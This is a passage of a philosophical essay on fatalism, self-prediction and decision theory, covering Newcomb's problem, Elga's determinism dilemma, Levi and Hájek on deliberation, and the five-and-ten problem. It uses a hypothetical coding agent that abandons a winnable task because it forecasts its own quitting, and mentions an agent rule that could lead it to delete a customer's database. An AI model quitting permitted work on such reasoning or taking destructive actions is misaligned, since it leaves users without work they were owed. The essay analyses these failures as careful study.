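Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to supply that claim. They treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor has also computed, much as two calculators compute the same sum. They compare imagining that you take both boxes while the forecast stays the same to imagining that a working calculator gets 6288 + 1048 wrong. They also argue that dominance can't settle the dispute, because which option dominates depends on what you hold fixed when you imagine choosing differently, which is what the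 two sides disagree about. Their account fits software particularly well, since a predictor might forecast a program's choice by running a copy of it.

Two-boxers reply that you can't influence what is in the box, whereas you can influence whether a patient recovers. The textbook illustrates this with an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. Your friend will tell you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. You know this advice without hearing it, so the argument concludes that you should follow it.

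The same test gives a different result for the patient. A friend who knew exactly how her illness would respond to treatment would tell her to call the doctor in the 60% of cases where she needs one, so the patient can't know in advance that her friend would advise staying at home. This seems to me the clearest difference between two-boxing and the lazy argument, and it holds even if one-boxers are right about Newcomb's problem for some other reason.

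One-boxers can point out that they nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. The textbook gives the standard answer that buying a business-class ticket doesn't make people rich, even though people who fly business class are richer than people in economy. Likewise, one-boxers get a million because someone has already put it in front of them.

Part of the dispute may be about causation itself. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, note that if declining the $1,000 did cause the million to be there, causal decision theorists would take one box too. They connect this with Dummett's work on affecting the past. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing without relying on the causal dominance principle, which they reject as false. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years, but nobody needs to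 settle it to reject the lazy argument, because causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that the patient see a doctor.

### When people think an AI has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem in four online studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the main task, Box A always held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI had predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take that box alone. Others read that a random device had filled the box. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was.

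| Study | Participants | Share one-boxing with an AI predictor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single choice | 200 | 41.0% | 26.0% with a random wheel |
| 2: single choice, no contact with the AI first | 601 in the whole study | 45.0% | 15.3% with a random generator |
| 2: single choice after a chat with the AI | same study | 42.0% | 15.3% after trial draws from the generator |
| 3: imagined everyday choices | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no predictor, 36.6% with a human expert |

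Across the first two studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. The chat made no clear difference, although Naito and Shirado had instructed the chatbot to profile each person psychologically and end by claiming to know what they would do next. One of the imagined choices was whether to accept an interview with a second company after the first had predicted whether you would. In the imagined choices, a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than an AI.

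Naito and Shirado call their explanation "predictive binding". People assume that the AI has foreseen what they will do, and they see their eventual choice as carrying out what they were already going to do. The choice and the prediction then seem linked, so the only possible outcomes seem to be one box with $3 in it or two boxes with $1 in total. Because the prediction is already settled, people feel that their own future behaviour is partly settled too.

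This reasoning is nearly the opposite of fatalism, which treats something that depends on effort as if it were fixed. These participants treated a fixed sum as if it depended on them. They were also wrong about the predictor, because the AI made no predictions. In the first study, the program put $3 in Box B for every participant in the AI condition, so each person who one-boxed gave up a dollar and gained nothing.

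Evidential reasoning doesn't fully explain their choices either. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants facing the AI estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers' estimates did not differ significantly from two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado think this suggests that the felt connection between intention and action matters as well as belief in the predictor. Their statistical model fits that idea, but the 82.6% probability that the AI story strengthened the connection is not decisive. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task, since 15% to 26% took one box even when a random device had filled it, which neither theory recommends. Participants' beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with their choices.

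In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the program always predicted two-boxing, so Box B was always empty. In this group, the share whose choices matched the prediction rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling pattern, but a simpler explanation is that people noticed the empty box and started taking the dollar. That explanation accounts less easily for the 30.6% who still took only Box B in the last round, after it had been empty four times.

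### When the laws of nature are the predictor

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together work like a perfect predictor of your choices. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) uses this to build a dilemma from two bets. In both, you are fairly confident in a deterministic theory of physics, D, and can either raise your hand or keep it down.

In the first bet, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. You think D is probably true and you can't influence the laws of nature, so you should raise your hand.

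The second bet is about the state of the world at the start of 1900. Let H be the statement that this state, together with D, implies that you raise your hand now. You get a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if you keep your hand down. You can't influence the world of 1900, so a causal decision theorist will keep their hand down and collect the bonus, just as in Newcomb's problem.

Both answers are attractive, but Elga proves that a very wide class of decision theories cannot deliver both. These theories value an option by supposing that you take it and asking how likely each result is on that supposition. They include evidential decision theory and the standard forms of causal decision theory. The proof is short:

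1. Suppose you raise your hand. If D is true, then H is true as well, so H is at least as likely as D.
2. Suppose you keep it down. If H is true, then D must be false, because together they imply that you raise it. So D's being false is at least as likely as H.
3. For keeping your hand down to be right in the second bet, however large the prize and small the bonus, H must be at least as likely supposing you keep it down as supposing you raise it.
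4. It follows that D's being true, supposing you raise your hand, is no more likely than D's being false, supposing you keep it down. But raising your hand is right in the first bet only if it is more likely.

The dilemma arises because, in a deterministic world, you can't imagine acting differently while keeping both the past and the laws of physics the same. Elga considers several ways out, including giving up one of the two answers or looking for a new kind of decision theory, but doesn't choose between them. The dilemma doesn't support the lazy argument, because the patient isn't betting on those laws or on the year 1900, and her call still helps to cause her recovery.

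Fusco defends causal decision theory by questioning whether you would have the same credences when facing each bet. The prizes on offer can change what you expect to do, which changes what you think a good predictor would have predicted, or what the laws of nature would have implied, about your choice.

Fusco's example is a woman in Hoboken who is 75% sure that she will stay there tonight rather than take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. By her estimate, staying is worth about 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going about 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she grows more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays. In a different problem, the predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus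 whatever it predicted. Going gets her $5 more whichever prediction was made. As she leans towards going, she grows less confident that she has the $20, but she still gets on the bus.

She starts both problems with the same credences and finishes with different ones. Fusco argues that the same can happen with Elga's bets. The proof rules out holding the same credences when you make each choice, but you could still start from the same credences and make both choices. If you faced both bets at once, you would have to add the prizes together, and keeping your hand down would dominate only if the bonus was larger than the prize for betting correctly on D.

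One difficulty with this answer is that, on the usual account of how such credences shift, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the woman settles for $10 in the first problem because she started out expecting to stay. If she had started out expecting to go, she would have ended up with $15. Fusco prefers a version that lets her raise her confidence in going, even though going looks worse at first, until it looks better. This version requires her to have credences about her own choice while she is still making it, and to be able to change them at will. Fusco accepts that if the woman can't, there is reason to doubt that she is facing a decision at all.

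## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still deciding?

Some philosophers think the woman in Hoboken can't have credences about whether she will take the bus while she is making up her mind. Isaac Levi, who defended this view at greatest length, summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, states the thesis more exactly, as the claim that nobody who is deliberating about what to do can rationally hold credences about what they will do. On this view, other people can still have credences about your choice, and you can have them about what you will choose next week.

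If the thesis is true, it removes the forecast that misled the coding agent with nine failing tests. The thesis directly rules out that agent's 25% credence that it would continue. It also rules out its 15% credence in success, because the agent could otherwise work backwards from it, using a formula that Rabinowicz (2002) gives in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*:

If an agent assigns S a probability of 0.15 overall, 0.6 if it continues and 0 if it stops, these values imply a 0.25 probability that it will continue: P(continue) = [P(S) − P(S | stop)] / [P(S | continue) − P(S | stop)] = (0.15 − 0) / (0.6 − 0) = 0.25.

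The agent would have only its two conditional probabilities, 0.6 and 0, which are all it needs to choose well. It would have no overall forecast of success on which to base a fatalist argument.

This protection has limits even if the thesis is true. The thesis concerns what is rational, so a program that reasons badly may still assign a probability to its current choice. The thesis also covers only the current choice. Levi allowed an agent to have credences about how it would choose later if it took a certain first step, so a planner could still predict that it would quit at step thirty.

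Rabinowicz separates this strong thesis from a weak one, that you can't be certain of your choice while you are making it. The weak thesis is easier to believe, since little seems left to deliberate about once you are certain. Such certainty also causes trouble for formal agents in the five-and-ten problem. But an agent that is 25% confident of continuing isn't certain of its choice, so only the strong thesis would help it.

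### Betting on your own choice

Many philosophers measure credences by bets. If you would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is about something you are still deciding.

Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and drinking the white would be worth $4 more to you. Someone offers you one of two tickets that pay out if you order red. The prices and prizes are Rabinowicz's.

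| Ticket | Price | Prize | Price as a share of prize | Net winnings if you order red | Overall, after giving up the white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 | $15 | two-thirds | $5 | $1 better off |
| Small | $4 | $6 | two-thirds | $2 | $2 worse off |

You should buy the large ticket and order red, but turn down the small one and order white. If the tickets were bets on rain, you would buy both or neither, because they offer the same odds. So your willingness to bet on your own order depends on how much you could win, not on how likely you think you are to order red. Spohn concluded that you have no credence about your own order that the bet could measure.

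Rabinowicz replies that buying the large ticket makes sense only if you are sure you would then order red, since otherwise you might lose $10. That seems to require certainty that you will act rationally, which conflicts with the weak thesis. He therefore repairs the argument by saying that being offered the ticket makes you more likely to order red, so the bet changes the credence it was meant to measure. But a bet on next week's dinner would do the same, and Levi thinks you can have credences about that dinner.

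A defender could say that a bet on next week's dinner would work if you forgot it by then, whereas you have no time to forget a bet on tonight's. Rabinowicz accepts that this may save the argument, but only for people who insist that credences are betting rates, an assumption he thinks we should give up. Hájek makes the same point with an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. Nobody would infer that he has no credence about falling asleep on an ordinary night. Eriksson and Rabinowicz extend the objection to bets in general in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*.

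Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure a credence about your own choice. You agree to trade a ticket at a set price with no idea whether you will have to buy it or sell it, so the deal gives you no reason to prefer either wine. Suppose you are 70% confident that you will order red, and the ticket pays $10 if you do. At a price of $6, buying would gain you $1 on average and selling would lose you $1. At $7, both would average zero. If you judge a deal by the worse of these two averages, you will accept only at $7, which reveals your credence of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that hardly anyone is that uncertain about which side of a bet they will be on, and under Levi's own rule for such cases, you would refuse the deal. Still, it is hard to maintain that the credence makes no sense when we can describe a bet that would reveal it.

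### Could you be certain of choosing well?

Levi's main argument also starts with a bet. You prefer white to red, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $10 if you order white. You can buy the ticket and order white, so any price up to $10 leaves you no worse off. Your betting rate for white is therefore 1, and if credences are betting rates, you are certain that you will order white. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

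1. If you have credences about your options, you must be certain that you will choose rationally.
2. So you are certain that you won't take any option that the rules of rational choice forbid.
3. An option that you are certain you won't take is not available to you.
4. So the rules never forbid an available option.
5. But rules that never forbid anything are no guide to choosing, and the rules of rational choice are supposed to be a guide.
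6. So you can't have credences about your options.

Hájek attacks nearly every step of the argument. He sees no reason why rational people must be certain that they will choose rationally, since they have evidence of their own lapses and should take it into account. Even someone who was certain of choosing the best option might not yet know which one it was. A chess program that always plays the move its search rates highest can't identify that move until the search has finished. Levi might say that an ideal reasoner sees the answer at once, but Hájek replies that such a reasoner would have nothing left to deliberate about.

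He also objects to the word "available". If a restaurant offered shots of petrol, you could be certain that you wouldn't order one and still be able to order it. And if you like red and white wine equally and decide to toss a fair coin to choose between them, you should have a credence of one half that you will choose each.

Rabinowicz challenges the betting argument. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate unless sure of changing lanes. Similarly, you might be willing to buy the ticket and order white, but unwilling to pay $10 for the ticket if you had any doubt about what you would order.

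Levi (2007) answers this in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In his example, buying the ticket and ordering white is a single option, and treating it as an option means being sure you can carry it out. To judge the ticket on its own, you would have to treat your order as outside your control, and then you wouldn't be deliberating about it. That is a fair defence of the example, but Levi also says he always meant the conclusion to depend on credences being betting rates. If they are not, he agrees that a deliberating agent can coherently have credences about its options, and objects only that they are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

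This claim is much weaker than the slogan, and it doesn't rule out fatalism, because a program can store a useless number and then misuse it.

Spohn had also argued that predicting your own choice is useless while you are deciding. He said that to choose between acts, you need to know what each would lead to and how much you would like that outcome, but not how likely you are to do it. Rabinowicz suggests two uses for such predictions. One is saving effort, because an option that looks unattractive and that you probably won't take may not deserve much thought. This could be a bad habit in an agent that tends to quit, since expecting to stop would lead it to give little thought to continuing.

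The other use is in decisions where leaning toward one option gives you a reason to choose the other. In the standard example, Death is waiting for you in one of two cities and is good at predicting where you will go. The more confident you become that you will go to the first, the more likely it is that Death is there, so you start to favour the second, and the same reasoning then pushes you back toward the first. This indecision is difficult to describe without credences about your own choice.

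### Do you know less than an onlooker?

Huw Price has defended the thesis without relying on bets. He argues that, from your point of view as the person choosing, there is no evidence about how you will choose, because your special authority over the choice overrides any prediction.

Hájek thinks this is backwards. You know about your past choices, as an onlooker might, and you can also feel yourself leaning towards the red. If your authority makes other evidence worthless, then the onlookers are the ones who should have no credence, because they lack your evidence.

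That reply works if "authority" means having the best information. But Price seems to mean something more like a judge's authority over a verdict. A judge might know better than anyone that she has ruled for the defence in 70% of similar cases, but she still shouldn't use that figure to work out what to rule today.

James Joyce, a decision theorist, tries to respect this kind of authority without giving up credences. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses his account. Joyce thinks that beliefs about your own decisions can be self-fulfilling. Becoming certain that you have decided to order red is part of deciding to order red, so the belief supplies its own evidence. You are therefore entitled to set aside earlier evidence about what you were likely to do. Joyce calls this principle evidential autonomy.

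On this account, the coding agent could start with a credence of 0.25 that it will continue, based on what similar agents have done. Comparing continuing, which is worth 50, with stopping, which is worth 0, raises that credence, and the agent has decided when it reaches 1. By then, its credence in success has risen from 0.15 to 0.6. This works only if deciding to continue reliably leads to continuing. Joyce also limits the principle to the present decision, so an agent that decides to continue at round 50 can't ignore evidence that it will reconsider at round 60.

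Joyce adds that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to *A*, so I should *A*." An agent that stops because it expects to stop commits this fallacy. The coding agent committed it less obviously when it used 15% for both options, since that figure includes its own expected quitting. Levi and Spohn disagree with Joyce about whether an agent can have a credence about the choice it is making, but they would also reject this reasoning, because all three agree that such a credence shouldn't affect how the agent rates its options. That agreement is more useful against the lazy argument than the crowding-out thesis is.

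Liu and Price ask why the reasoning is always a fallacy, given that someone might do what they had predicted just to prove themselves right. They answer that this person's reason is the remembered fact that they once made a prediction, not their present credence about what they will do.

### What would it cost to have no forecast?

Hájek also gives arguments of his own. He thinks that deliberating people are plainly uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. They can also compare how likely they are to take different options. While choosing your wine, you can judge that you are more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink petrol. If you are choosing between two jobs and one employer offers another $10,000, it is natural to think you have become more likely to take that job, even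 though you haven't decided.

The gaps in your credences would also extend to other events. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and you know that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. A credence that she will worry would fix your credence that you will go there, so under the thesis you can have neither. If you know that your twin always chooses as you do, you can't have a credence about your twin's choice either.

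The gaps cause problems for the mathematics too. The usual definition of the coding agent's conditional probability is

P(S | continue) = P(S and continue) / P(continue) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

If the thesis removes P(continue), this fraction is undefined, and the agent seems to lose the 0.6 it needs. A defender of the thesis can avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by a fraction. Rabinowicz thinks evidential decision theory could survive with that change, and Hájek prefers this treatment for other reasons, so the objection is not decisive.

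A stranger problem arises when you don't know who you are. Hájek imagines that you study someone's options and habits, form credences about what they will choose, and then find out that the person is you. It would be odd if your credences then disappeared. A language model could be in this position if it read an unlabelled log, estimated that the agent in it would probably stop, and then learned that the log was its own.

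Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are harmless because we live with similar ones all the time. The title comes from Hájek's name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she learned something important, and she is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75% confident would now be misleading. She may still have a record of her old credence, but she has suspended it until she finishes thinking. Similarly, nobody should rely on an airport arrivals board while its flaps are still turning. Liu and Price propose that deliberating is a kind of updating, during which you can no longer rely on your old forecast of what you will do.

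This explains why someone might lose a credence without getting any new evidence against it. It does less to explain the comparisons Hájek mentions. Even in the garden, Marple should think it at least as likely that the butler did it as that he did it with a candlestick. So she must keep some of her beliefs about the butler after updating, and you could likewise keep some of yours about your own choice.

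A faster thinker would have shorter gaps, so updating is only part of Liu and Price's account. Their deeper reason comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by examining your own mind. In the same way, you answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what there is reason to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest house owner asking a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he expects to order it. If the guest is still deciding, the second question just repeats the first.

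They admit that much of the dispute is about what "credence" means. A deliberating agent can obviously have a credence about its own choice if any stored estimate counts as one. The thesis that it can't is much more plausible if a credence has to be an estimate that the agent currently relies on.

### Is choosing wine too easy an example?

Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, accepts that Hájek's criticisms are very damaging, but argues that he misses the best version of the thesis and the motivation for it. Following Berislav Marušić, she considers a choice that, unlike choosing a wine, takes willpower to carry out. Someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner goes by her record, she should expect to give up training, and it is hard to resolve sincerely to do what you don't expect to do. If she believes that she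 will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, considers the opposite case, people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

Vavova then imagines another runner who always keeps her resolutions but can enter the race only by winning a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But whether the first woman keeps training is up to her, unlike the result of a lottery. If she treats her 30% chance like a lottery chance, she is mistaken about what she controls, and that mistake may cause her to fail.

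Vavova thinks that an agent can still predict its own choice while deliberating, though deliberation complicates the prediction. A smoker who wants to quit should know that most attempts fail, because that is a reason to arrange support and to avoid quitting during a stressful month. The failure rate is useful for deciding how to quit, even if it shouldn't be taken to settle whether the attempt will work.

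That is a sensible description of how people ought to use their records, but Vavova leaves open what the runner's credence should be. She suggests that the runner could put her own chance of failure below the statistical rate because the outcome is up to her. But keeping her earlier resolutions was also up to her, and she broke 70% of them. Vavova also suggests treating the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. That seems more reasonable, since a few old resolutions may be poor evidence about this one, but a long enough record of similar attempts would be hard to dismiss.

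### The box that does the opposite

A forecast can also come from somebody else. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. You enter a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. Such a box would be easy to build and needs no randomness.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict everything in a deterministic universe. If this intelligence had to enter its prediction into the box, it would be wrong every time. More knowledge or computing power wouldn't help, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. To account for that, the intelligence would have to predict its own prediction, then revise it, and repeat this endlessly.

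Ismael's argument is compatible with determinism. Even if the complete state of the universe fixes everything that happens, a predictor inside the universe might be unable to learn that state in time. In special relativity, for example, some influences on a future event start too far away for any signal from them to have reached the predictor yet.

Someone who wrote down a prediction and kept it hidden could be right about Ismael's box every time, provided they knew what prediction, if any, the box would receive. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also hides its forecast, so the box is no objection to it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a broader claim, that full information won't always be enough to predict a free agent, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The box supports that claim only for predictions that reach the agent.

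The box example doesn't show that credences about a choice are impossible either, because the box responds to a definite prediction of red or green. Suppose an agent responds to a stated probability instead. It continues 90% of the time if told that its chance of continuing is 0%, and 10% of the time if told that it is 100%, with the rate falling steadily in between. A forecast of 50% would then be exactly right, even though a higher forecast always makes the agent less likely to continue.

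Other boxes would respond to predictions in other ways.

| Box | If told "red" | If told "green" | Predictions that come true when revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Flashes green | Flashes red | Neither |
| Compliant | Flashes red | Flashes green | Both |
| Indifferent | Flashes green | Flashes green | Only "green" |

The compliant box matters most for fatalism. An agent behaves like this box if it gives up when told it will give up and carries on when told it will carry on. A forecast that it will quit comes true, but the opposite forecast would have too. The forecast's success is therefore no evidence that the agent would have quit without reading it.

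Ismael thinks decisions work similarly. If you ask a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct, so it is free to display the answer whose effects it prefers. You are in the same position when you ask yourself what you will decide. She suggests treating your decision as free and then basing your expectations on it, allowing for how reliably you do what you decide. In her words, decisions "feed into prediction, without being constrained by it."

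### What if a separate module makes the forecast?

Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the thesis could picture the mind as having one module that forms credences and another that makes choices. The first could hold a forecast of your action as long as the second had no access to that forecast. This is a speculative theory of people, but engineers can build an AI system this way. For example, one model could do the coding while a second reads the trajectory after each round and estimates the chance that the first will continue, say 25%.

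On Levi and Spohn's view, the coding model has no use for this estimate when it decides whether to continue. Engineers could therefore give it only the two conditional probabilities and withhold the 25% and the 15%. Rabinowicz would ask why they should withhold a harmless number. Withholding it may be unnecessary if the coding model reasons well, but it is a sensible precaution if the model is prone to fatalist inference, whether or not the crowding-out thesis is true.

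Hájek and Joyce would not object in principle to the coding model seeing the estimate, as long as it ignored the estimate when rating its options. On Joyce's view, the estimate should also change as the model decides. If the second model still reported 25% after the first had firmly decided to continue, the system would contain two conflicting forecasts, and the 25% estimate would be out of date. The estimate could still help a supervisor decide how much computing time to reserve.

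Liu and Price discuss a similar case, in which a person's phone assistant constantly predicts what they will do. They don't count the assistant as part of the agent because it has no responsibility for the decision, just as a phone that predicts the rulings of a tennis line-calling system isn't an umpire. But engineers could give the forecasting model authority over the decision. If they set the system to end any run whose estimated chance of continuing fell below 30%, the 25% estimate would end a run that had a 60% chance of success if it carried on. The system would stop because it was likely to stop, even if neither model had reasoned that way.

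On Vavova's view, a low estimate would be a reason to change how the system works, perhaps by saving its progress more often or splitting the job into smaller pieces. Ismael's box is also a reason to test the estimate. If the second model learned its 25% from runs in which the coding model never saw a forecast, the figure may be wrong when the forecast is in the coding model's context window. To find out, engineers would have to show the coding model the estimate in some runs but not others, and compare how often it continues.

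## What goes wrong when a formal agent knows what it will do?

A computer program can come close to being certain of a choice while it is still making it, because it may be able to read its own code and work out what the code will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the trouble this causes with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It should obviously take the ten. But an agent that reasons about itself in a fairly natural way may take the five, because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing.

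Part of the problem appears even in ordinary probability. If the coding agent with nine failing tests were certain that it would stop, its probability of success given that it continued would be 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that uses logical proof instead of probability does get an answer, but the answer can be misleading.

### How the agent proves that the ten is worthless

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a short program that has access to its own code and to the code of its world. The world simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent works as follows:

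1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If one of these proofs has x greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

You would expect the search to turn up nothing in favour of the five. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. It concerns proof systems that are strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "If there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can also prove P. With □P standing for "there is a proof of P", the theorem is

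□(□P → P) → □P.

This is surprising, because it seems a system should be able to prove "If there is a proof of P, then P is true" for any sentence P, including false ones.

Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent's search will find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The world pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
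4. The agent does not take the ten. In elementary logic, an if-sentence with a false first part is true, so "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
6. The proof system can follow steps 1 to 5 for itself, because it has the code of both the agent and the world. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

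Steps 1 to 5 show only what would follow if the proof existed. Löb's theorem then supplies the actual proof, so the argument is not circular. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof a "spurious proof".

Nothing in the proof is false. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" is also true, and it follows directly from the code of the world. The agent could prove that too, but it takes the five if any proof implies that the five yields more.

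That makes the example look rigged, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly. If their agent instead looked for short proofs first and acted on the first one it found, it would take the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the world's code were more convoluted but still paid out the same amounts, the agent might find a spurious proof first.

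Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent should think about options it won't take. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will struggle to choose between two banknotes. People can also be bad at thinking about options they won't take. Someone who knows that they will take the ten may find it hard to imagine taking the five, and conclude that they would have to be blind to do it. But that does no harm, because they still take the ten.

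### Is this the lazy argument?

The spurious proof depends on the same loose use of "if" that Dummett found in the air-raid argument. Both arguments use an "if" sentence about an act that nobody performs as though it described what the act would lead to.

However, the agent in the five-and-ten problem thinks its choice makes a difference of five dollars, so it isn't a fatalist. Its mistake about which choice is better is closer to a bad forecast than to a fatalist inference.

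The two arguments also differ in whether acting on them can show that they are wrong. If you stay in bed during an air raid because you accept "If I take no precautions, I will survive", you have made the "if" part true, and a bomb could then prove you wrong. When the agent takes the five because it accepts "If I take the ten, I get nothing", it makes the "if" part false. That makes the whole sentence true, so nothing that happens can prove the agent wrong.

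Accepting the pessimistic half of the lazy argument can prevent the test that would refute it in the same way. A patient who stays home because she thinks "If I call the doctor, I will die anyway" never finds out whether the doctor could have cured her. If the coding agent stops because it accepts "If I continue, the tests will still fail", that sentence is true in the loose sense, even though continuing would have succeeded six times in ten.

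### Four repairs and what they cost

Demski and Garrabrant think the obvious repair, keeping the agent from ever being completely certain of anything, often fails. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual proof within that 95%. Uncertainty also makes conditional probabilities well defined, but not necessarily sensible. In their example, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because a damaged agent would have many other problems, so it keeps going left. This estimate may be accurate, but it is based on the effects of the damage rather than on anything about the path itself.

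A coding agent that learns from records of similar agents could make this mistake. Suppose nearly all of those agents stop at a certain point, and the few that carry on do so because they have lost track of the task. Those few will usually fail, but their failures are little evidence of what an agent that still understood the task could achieve by carrying on.

A stronger repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent acts at random on a small fraction of occasions. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it will sometimes take the ten and see that it gets ten dollars. However, it will also keep making some bad choices. If it picks a note at random 2% of the time, it will take the five about once in a hundred tries, even after it has learned that the ten is better. The agent also must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as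 a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even then, a random act may have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole whenever it could.

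Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration by having the agent do something else if it becomes too sure of what it will do. An agent that uses proofs would take any action that it proves it won't take. This rule blocks the spurious proof. The world's code implies that taking the ten yields 10, so a proof that taking the ten yields 0 can be extended in a few lines to a proof that the agent won't take the ten. If the agent found that second proof, it would take the ten, and the conclusions of both proofs would be false. So if the proof system never proves anything false, and the agent searches far enough for proofs about its own actions, it will find no spurious proof.

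The agent is safe only as long as its reasoning is sound. If a bug lets it "prove" that it won't delete a customer's database, the rule makes it delete the database. A probabilistic version of the rule has a milder drawback. If an agent must never be more than 99% sure that it will take the ten, and its forecasts are accurate, it has to take the five about 1% of the time.

The remaining repair is to define "what would happen if I took the ten" without using the loose "if" or a conditional probability. This seems easy from the outside because anyone describing the five-and-ten problem has already divided the world into the agent and everything else. They can imagine putting a different agent into the problem and seeing how much that agent gets. Programmers make the same division for an ordinary chess program, which applies the rules of chess to each legal move without checking whether it is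 the kind of program that would play that move.

An agent that reasons about its own code has to make the division itself, and its code may make every option but one logically impossible. Most theories of counterfactuals don't cover logically impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory needs them, because an agent using it considers what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant listed this as a major open problem.

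### When two opposite forecasts are both accurate

Keeping an agent from predicting itself doesn't stop others from predicting it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent would fulfill whichever forecast it heard, a predictor could control it by choosing which forecast to reveal. Each of those forecasts is a fixed point, an input that a function returns unchanged. Here the function takes the forecast the agent believes and returns the true probability of the predicted action given that belief.

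Suppose the coding agent's credence in success affects whether it keeps going. It always stops if its credence is 0.05 or lower and always continues if its credence is 0.45 or higher. Between those values, its chance of continuing rises steadily with its credence. As before, the agent succeeds 60% of the time if it continues and never if it stops.

| Credence in success | Chance that it continues | True chance of success |
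|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

"I will fail" and "I will probably succeed", with a probability of 0.60, are both accurate if the agent believes them. The only other accurate forecast is 0.15, the agent's overall credence in the original example, but it is unstable. If a discouraging error message lowers the agent's credence to 0.10, its true chance of success falls to 0.075. If the agent corrects its forecast to match, the chance falls again, and repeated corrections take it down to 0. If good news raises the credence to 0.20, the same process takes it up to 0.60.

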